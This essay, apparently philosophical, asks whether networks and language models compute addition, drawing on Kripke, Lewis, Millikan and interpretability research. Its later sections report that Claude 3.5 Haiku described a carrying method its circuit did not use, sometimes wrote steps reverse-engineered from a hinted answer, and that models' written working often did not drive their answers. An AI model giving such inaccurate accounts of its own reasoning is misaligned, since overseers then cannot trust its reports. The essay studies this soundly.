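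The capped sum breaks the second rule when the total passes 199. Since 150 + 49 gives 199, the rule requires 200 for 150 + 50, but the network answers 190. The capped sum and plus both satisfy the rule on the covered sums, though, so we would still need a reason to hold the network to the rule beyond those sums.

Barman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from failures at this kind of boundary. They report that models add almost perfectly at the lengths they trained on and collapse on longer numbers, and they argue that a model that had learned the rule would carry on or decline gradually, for reasons such as limited memory. But the made-up network gets every sum right up to a total of 199 and every sum wrong from 200, only because it lacks one more unit. An eight-digit calculator also stops abruptly when a sum needs a ninth digit, and few people would conclude that it wasn't adding.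 A collapse shows where a mechanism stops working, but it doesn't show which function the mechanism was computing.

Whether the network uses a bag of heuristics or an algorithm matters more for this candidate than for any other. A neuron that responds to remainders may keep working on larger numbers, but a range neuron contributes nothing outside its range. So the heuristics in a bag could support different answers or stop working at different sizes. Column addition repeats the same step in every column, so it is much clearer what would count as continuing it to larger numbers. But a network that adds by columns in a single pass has a fixed number of layers and positions, so it can only add numbers up to some size.

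### A clean algorithm that gives 13 for 55 + 71

A clean algorithm may also work perfectly beyond the covered sums but compute a function other than plus. For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues' small network adds modulo 113 by adding angles on circles. Its inputs are the numbers from 0 to 112, which make 12,769 ordered pairs. For the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113, its outputs match plus, but for 55 + 71, where the sum is 126, it outputs 13.

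An observer who saw only the 6,441 agreeing pairs might conclude that the network adds. If she then worked out its algorithm, she would find that it wraps around in a circle and never outputs 126. The same method produces all the answers, with no separate exception for large sums. Finding this single procedure would correct her first guess, but it wouldn't make the function plus.

Similarly, Llama's circles by themselves add only modulo 100, so they give 30 for 60 + 70. If Llama turned out to find the hundreds digit with a patchwork of heuristics, those heuristics would be what took it beyond modular addition.

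Nobody calls the answer 13 a mistake, because Nanda and colleagues trained the network to add modulo 113. A shopkeeper who used the same network in a till would call it a mistake.

### The most natural function that fits

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the American philosopher David Lewis favours plus over its rivals because he thinks some properties are more natural than others. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural. Being "grue", which means being green before a certain date and blue afterwards, is much less so. When two interpretations fit a person's states and behaviour equally well, Lewis prefers the one that gives her thoughts more natural contents. Quaddition, his name for the function quus, does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. It is therefore "worse by a disjunction", which makes addition the default interpretation.

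Lewis thinks a candidate's naturalness is part of what makes it the content of a thought, and he doesn't mean this as a guess about human psychology. Someone who means plus therefore needs no extra mental state to exclude quaddition. She could still intend to quadd, but she would have to say or think something that favoured that interpretation.

Lewis wrote about people, but his approach applies readily to the made-up network, with one complication. Kripke's speaker has not yet answered any large sums, so both interpretations fit her record. The network answers 150 + 70, and its answer fits only the capped sum. Of the 1,000,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, only 20,100 have a sum below 200. If all pairs count equally, plus fits about 2 per cent of the network's answers, while the capped sum fits all of them. Lewis expects some trade-off between naturalness and fit, but he doesn't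 say how much weight to give each.

Lewis's solution works only if nothing in the person amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently. Similarly, the network has no part that detects a total of 200 and switches to another method; it just runs out of units. A second network could have enough units for sums up to 1,998 and an extra part that detects totals of 200 or more and forces the band back to the 190s. It would give the same answers as the first, but the capped sum would describe it much better than it describes the first, because the second network has machinery for producing the cap.

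Boghossian doubts that the theory works for arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Simplicity is a poor substitute because how simple a function is depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. In a programming language with a built-in command for the capped sum, that function would be as short to write as plus. Lewis recognises the general problem and answers that only a vocabulary of natural properties should count, but this leaves open which functions are natural.

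Plus still seems clearly more natural than the capped sum, which gives a lower answer for 150 + 70 than for 150 + 49. Its advantage over modular addition is less clear. Addition modulo 1,000 agrees with plus on every sum below 1,000 and has no arbitrary exceptions, and mathematicians routinely use modular addition. Naturalness may therefore exclude quus-like functions without selecting plus.

Another objection is that people usually know what they mean without working out which interpretation is most natural. This may be a serious problem for Lewis's account of speakers, but it hardly affects the made-up network, which has no beliefs about what it means.

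A function is equally natural whether a network computes it with a bag of heuristics or a single algorithm. The bag and the algorithm can differ in fit, because Lewis matches contents to a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. The part that forces the band back to the 190s would count in favour of the capped sum in either a bag or an otherwise tidy algorithm.

### What training selected for

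Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks for the standard in history. Her first example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts off to intercept passing females. If the female's image is a degrees from the centre of his retina and moves at v degrees per second, he turns by

a − v/10 ± 180 degrees

For an image at 60 degrees that moves at 100 degrees per second, this rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees. The male fly has a mechanism that follows the rule, presumably without any inner statement of it. The mechanism exists because earlier males that turned this way caught females. Millikan concludes that following the rule is a biological purpose of the fly.

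Millikan then considers a rival, the quoverfly rule, which is the same except that the male does nothing if the image moves at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. If no female ever approached at an angle that made her image move at that speed, both rules fit every successful chase in the history of the species. Millikan argues that the exception plays no part in explaining those successes, because we can explain them just as well without it. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the fur, not the colour.

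Millikan's next case closely resembles the case of 150 + 70. This time, the fly's mechanism has a blind spot, so males do nothing at those speeds. The quoverfly rule now describes exactly what every normal male is disposed to do. Millikan still thinks a male's purpose is to follow the original rule. Doing nothing never helped any ancestor reproduce, so a male that does nothing at those speeds falls short of his purpose.

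If the made-up network's parts survived training because they gave sums, its missing unit is a blind spot, and its answer of 190 to 150 + 70 is an error. If training had included the correct answer to that problem, it would be even clearer that 190 is an error, because training would have pushed the network away from it each time.

*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) denies that computers literally follow rules. It relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with one. Millikan adds an intermediate possibility, in which a system has the unexpressed purpose of conforming to a rule. The hoverfly can fail to conform to its rule without understanding anything, and so could a network.

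Millikan admits that her argument assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. Without that difference, a sceptic could say that the quoverfly rule is the basic one and the ordinary rule adds a complication. Her account therefore shares some of the difficulties of Lewis's. For example, we might not be able to tell from history alone whether training on sums below 113 selected for plus or for addition modulo 113, because both explain every success equally well.

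Language models learn to predict text, including its mistakes and jokes, so training can at most have selected for giving sums where a competent writer would give them. That purpose could still be general enough to cover sums that never appeared in the training text. Millikan points out that an animal can have a purpose no member of its species has had before. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no other rat has ever fallen ill after eating it, because it has the more general purpose of avoiding tastes that preceded an illness. Whether a language model's parts have so general a purpose depends on what explains their success in training, which may differ between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm. Training could have selected a neuron for sums from 240 to 270 entirely because it helped with sums in that range. A step that a network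 repeats in every column would have been selected because it helped with numbers of many sizes, so it is easier to credit with a general purpose. If the network is a bag of heuristics, the purpose of giving sums would have to belong to the network as a whole.

### The people who use and correct it

In his own solution, Kripke gives up looking for a fact that constitutes what a speaker means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, members of a community may say that someone means something by a word if they observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with theirs. For addition, Kripke expects her answers to agree with theirs, especially on simple sums. Her wrong answers should look like slips in a procedure like theirs, not bizarre answers such as 5 for 68 + 57.

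Anyone who asked the made-up network for 150 + 70 would call its answer of 190 wrong, but they might be less sure that the network means plus. It gets small sums right, and 190 could pass for a slip, but 198 for 999 + 999 looks bizarre. Most users would probably say that it can add small numbers but not large ones. They can judge its answers by the standard of addition without deciding whether it means anything by "+".

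Barman and colleagues object that a model does not take part in the practice as a speaker does. Other people hold a speaker to a rule over time, while a model under test is only checked against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. This is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as membership of a community. But people can apply a standard to something that doesn't take part in their practice. For example, a bus timetable can be wrong even though it can't respond to complaints. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a related argument about language: a model's outputs can be true or false even if its use of names is not connected to the chains of communication that link human speakers to what they name. The paper's title points to the intentions behind the model's design.

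A deeper objection is that people's practice is finite too. Nobody has added every pair of numbers, so the sums people have done also fit countless functions other than plus. Kripke accepts this. According to the sceptical argument he finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about a speaker's mind or social life constitutes what she means, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He therefore uses the practice to describe when we are entitled to say that someone means plus, not to explain what makes a function plus.

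Kripke's critics doubt that his solution is stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many interpreters think he treats "Jones means plus" as doing something other than stating a fact. But there must still be right and wrong occasions for saying it, so we need to know what makes one rule for using the sentence correct, which is the original problem again. George Wilson instead thinks Kripke allows for facts about meaning, as long as we accept that people settle what they mean only over time.

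Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the made-up network. The sum 150 + 70 is outside the network's covered range but well inside ours. People have an established practice of answering 220, and they can use that practice to correct the network even if it doesn't determine what they should say about numbers nobody has ever added. The sceptic's problem arises for sums beyond human practice, and most sums people give language models are well within it.

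Users seldom know how a model adds, so they would call 190 wrong whether it came from a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. The mechanism could matter to Kripke's condition about slips, but errors can be misleading evidence of the mechanism. When GPT-J's answers are off by exactly 10, the errors look like missed carries, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence suggests another cause.

### Three conclusions about 190

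People who accept that the covered sums don't select plus could go on to say three different things about the answer 190.

They could say that no function is fixed, so 190 is neither right nor wrong. They would then have to show that every candidate for what fixes the function fails, including those based on training and use. The objections that come closest to showing this are about finite records and finite capacities, and they apply to people too. If those objections succeed, nobody means plus, and finding a bag of heuristics in a particular network adds nothing to them. The network would still have definite outputs, but there would be no standard for judging them.

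They could say instead that the network computes some function other than plus. If that function is the capped sum, 190 is correct. If it is addition restricted to numbers from 0 to 99, the problem is outside the function's domain. The restricted function agrees with plus on all the covered sums, so if those sums aren't enough to show that the network computes plus, they aren't enough to show that it computes the restricted function either. Choosing the restricted function therefore needs a further reason, just as choosing plus does, even if the restricted function seems more cautious because it doesn't extend beyond the evidence. A part of the network dedicated to producing the cap would be a reason to prefer the capped sum, and a much stronger one than a missing unit.

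Or they could say that facts outside the circuit make plus the standard, so 190 is an error. This fits both premises of the argument, and it is the most plausible of the three answers for a network that was trained on correct sums and whose users want sums. But it means that two identical networks could have different functions, just as a chip identical to the faulty Pentium would not have been faulty if its buyer had wanted the quotients it gave.

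## The rule a model states and the sums it works out in writing

Researchers can also ask a language model how it added. The model can describe column addition, but the description alone is poor evidence that it used that method. It can also write out the columns before it answers, which is better evidence only if the answer depends on them.

### Haiku's account of 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But its circuit combined the sum's rough size with its last digit and had no step for carrying.

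The researchers think Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text includes explanations that people wrote, and Haiku learned to produce similar ones. Its method of adding came from weight adjustments that improved its predictions. Nothing in training would make the explanation match the circuit. If this is right, Haiku should give much the same account of a sum it has never done. A researcher could test this by typing the answer 95 into the conversation herself and then asking Haiku how it got that answer.

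The mismatch shows that Haiku's explanation is unreliable evidence of its method. It doesn't show that Haiku was lying, which would require it to have some record of the real method and misreport it. It also doesn't show that Haiku can't carry. The explanation is correct at every step and justifies the answer 95, so Haiku did add the numbers by columns, but too late to affect that answer. This evidence comes from one conversation with one small model.

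### How well people report their methods

People can also be wrong about how they do arithmetic, for example if they count so fast that it feels like remembering. But the people studied in *Give or Take* reported a mix of recall, counting and other strategies, rather than just reciting a method they learned at school. Psychologists can also check such reports against response times, since someone who counts on from 9 should take longer to work out 9 + 4 than 9 + 2. A model's single pass runs through the same layers for every sum, so its timing can't be used to check its reports in the same way.

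According to *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a pupil's working shows how she reached her answer, but a model's is only more output. A pupil's working doesn't always show this, though, because she can copy an answer from a neighbour and fill in the working afterwards. If she writes down each digit and carry and then reads her answer off the page, the written steps are her method, even if we don't know how she did each one in her head. A model's written steps could also be its method if it gets its answer from them.

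### Column addition in 200 cases

Each step of column addition takes one digit from each number and a carry of 0 or 1. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. If the digits are a and b and the incoming carry is c, the step is

digit to write = the last digit of a + b + c

new carry = 1 if a + b + c is 10 or more, otherwise 0

The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry never exceeds 1 and no new cases arise, however long the numbers are. For 478 + 256, the steps are:

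| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 734. After each column, the digits written so far, plus the carry at its place value, equal the sum of the parts already added. After the units, 4 + 10 = 8 + 6, and after the tens, 34 + 100 = 78 + 56. Every step preserves this equality because the two digits plus the incoming carry always equal the digit written plus ten times the new carry. This is why using the 200 memorised entries in this way amounts to addition, while using the entries in the parcel depot's wall chart does not.

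Written working therefore changes the argument from covered sums. A model that answers in a single pass has to handle 478 + 256 as a whole, but one that writes out each column needs only totals up to 19. These are far below the limits of the circuit studies, although those studies tested pairs of numbers, not two digits and a carry. The same finite mechanism can then work out sums of any length that fits in the text. Baeumel and colleagues found that models that write the first digit of an answer first have to guess the carry. Working from right to left removes that guess, because the carry is already on the page when the model needs it.

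Besides handling the 200 cases, the model has to find the next two digits, keep the columns aligned and stop at the right place. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on written multiplication, treats picking out a digit and attaching a digit to the left of a number as separate skills to learn. Llama 3 reads 478 as one token, so even finding the 7 takes a small computation. It could avoid this by adding whole tokens, but then it would need two million cases (1,000 × 1,000 × 2) instead of 200.

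A small network can multiply very long numbers when each step is small. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with only 321 parameters that made no errors multiplying numbers 683 times as long as those in its training. The network arranges long multiplication so that each step involves only neighbouring cells. This result doesn't show that a language model learns such simple local rules.

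The other network, from *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), is a six-layer transformer with about 10.6 million parameters. It added two numbers almost perfectly but got every multi-digit multiplication wrong, even though it wrote out its working. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right but failed on the last line. Written working helps only if each step is small enough for a single pass, and the last line's format required the network to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

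### Following a procedure for many steps

Current models can add very long numbers. In tests without tools, Hou and colleagues estimated the number length at which each model gets half of its additions right: 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. But they asked for each answer as a plain number, so these figures don't show whether the models added column by column.

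In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can carry out a procedure they already have. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan, or to know anything that wasn't in the prompt.

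If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has an even chance of getting through H steps without a mistake, where

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With p at 99 per cent, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 693. Real models fell short of these figures. All but the smallest models tested were almost perfect on the first step, yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

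Accuracy fell over the turns partly because errors led to more errors. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Even so, the more errors they put in, the less often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. Past errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones.

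Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the gain from written reasoning is too large to dismiss.

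*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had used puzzles to reach a gloomier conclusion, that reasoning models are limited in following logical procedures. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 8 discs takes at least 255 moves, and the models began to fail at about this size. Even with the solution algorithm in the prompt, they failed at about the same size.

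The paper drew several published replies within weeks, including *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In their reply, Sinha and colleagues point out that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong, so the failure lies in executing the plan and not in reasoning. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models already had it. A pupil who slips in the fortieth column of a sum still knows the rule, but a model that always breaks down after a certain number of steps can't use the rule to go any further.

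Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* that giving models explicit rules for addition lowered their performance by 81.2 per cent on average. When the models explained the sums in their own way, their accuracy stayed at its usual level. The models therefore seem to have had trouble with the rules they were given, not with writing an explanation.

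Yan and colleagues also found more than 1,700 cases in which a model gave different answers to A + B and B + A. They take these findings as evidence that models rely on memorised patterns. The published version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 models on numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. With numbers that long, the mismatched answers could also come from random slips in a general procedure. Such slips do not explain the trouble with explicit rules as easily.

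### Whether the answer depends on the working

A model might write out correct steps and still get its answer some other way. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, looked for this in two-digit multiplication. They had three models write out two partial products, add them and state the result. For 47 × 36, the partial products are 282 and 1,410, which add up to 1,692. The researchers then changed one partial product by 1 to 9, for instance from 282 to 285. A model that adds the written partial products should now write 1,695.

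They used the results of such tests to train a linear probe that predicts whether the model will use the partial products, based on the model's internal state just before it writes the total. The table gives the results as percentages. "Working adds up" means the two partial products sum to the stated answer, which can happen even if a product is wrong.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
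|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34.7 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| Working adds up and the model uses it | 12.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Working adds up but the model does not use it | 7.9 | 23.6 | 15.8 |
| Working does not add up but the model uses it | 26.2 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Working does not add up and the model does not use it | 53.7 | 10.2 | 23.8 |

Llama's answer apparently didn't come from its written working in 39 per cent of the cases where that working was correct. The figure was 29 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Gemma. In these cases the working seems to be like Haiku's account of carrying, a sound justification that didn't produce the answer.

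These figures are rough, because the probes were right in 83 to 91 per cent of unseen cases across the study's tasks. Hong and colleagues also say that whenever the model doesn't use the working, it recalls the answer directly, but the test can't establish that. A model would fail the test if it made a slip in adding 285 and 1,410. It would also fail if it corrected the error in 47 × 6 = 285, as someone who understood the method should.

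Further training strengthened the link between the written working and the answer. Fine-tuning the models on examples in which the working matched the internal computation raised Gemma's accuracy from 62.9 to 81.4 per cent. In cases that had moved towards agreement after training, changing a partial product altered the output 72 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent before. Some of this rise is due to the choice of cases, since the rise over the whole test set was smaller. Still, the result suggests that models can learn to rely on the steps they write.

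Lindsey and colleagues found that when they gave Haiku a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that would lead to that number. When it computed the square root of 0.64, an easier problem, its circuit did contain the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64.

### The written procedure as the missing rule

One could propose that column addition, written out step by step, is the single rule that researchers have not found in a single forward pass. The written steps would then follow the rule, and the model's heuristics would be no more of a problem than a pupil's half-remembered number facts.

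This proposal's generality is a strong point in its favour. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B, after fine-tuning on base-9 addition, failed on a whole region of test sums, and concludes that such models depend on having seen closely related cases. A long sum may have no close match in the training text, but each of its columns is one of 200 familiar cases. Writing out steps also helps with multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90 per cent of the time without written reasoning, but even frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers unless they write out steps.

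Writing out the steps also makes correction possible. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025) describes a model that adds 601 and 106 step by step and gets 717. In its first line, the model writes that 601 has 6 hundreds, 1 ten and 1 one. The later steps are correct, so a reader can see that the model misread a digit but otherwise followed the method, which the answer alone would not show.

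But the example also shows that a model still has to apply a rule once it is written down. In a story by Lewis Carroll, the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles writes down that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, but still won't draw the conclusion. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares this to trying to correct a reasoning model that repeats the right statements without acting on them. Someone could write "8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1" at the top of the page, but the model would still have to recognise when the instruction applies and carry it out. It does that in a single pass, presumably with the kind of heuristics and partial calculations that the written rule was supposed to replace. Kripke's sceptic could also reinterpret "carry", as he reinterpreted "count".

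The written rule doesn't show what the model computes in a single pass. It can organise many small computations into a procedure that adds numbers of any length, and where the answer depends on the written working, we can fairly say the model followed that procedure. But Haiku answered 95 in one word and wrote out the columns only afterwards, so they can't settle which function it computed. The standard for that answer has to come from something else, such as training or use.

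A procedure that begins in writing can also become part of how a model answers without writing, at least if the model is trained for that purpose. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with training that gets a model to internalise written steps. To get each digit of a product, a model needs the column's total with the incoming carry, and this can depend on many pairs of digits. The model that had internalised the steps used all the digits it needed, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model did not.

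Under the proposal, a model's written column addition would take precedence over its immediate answers, as a person's counting takes precedence over a faulty memory. But for 601 + 106, the model would very probably have correctly answered 707 if nobody had asked it to show its working.
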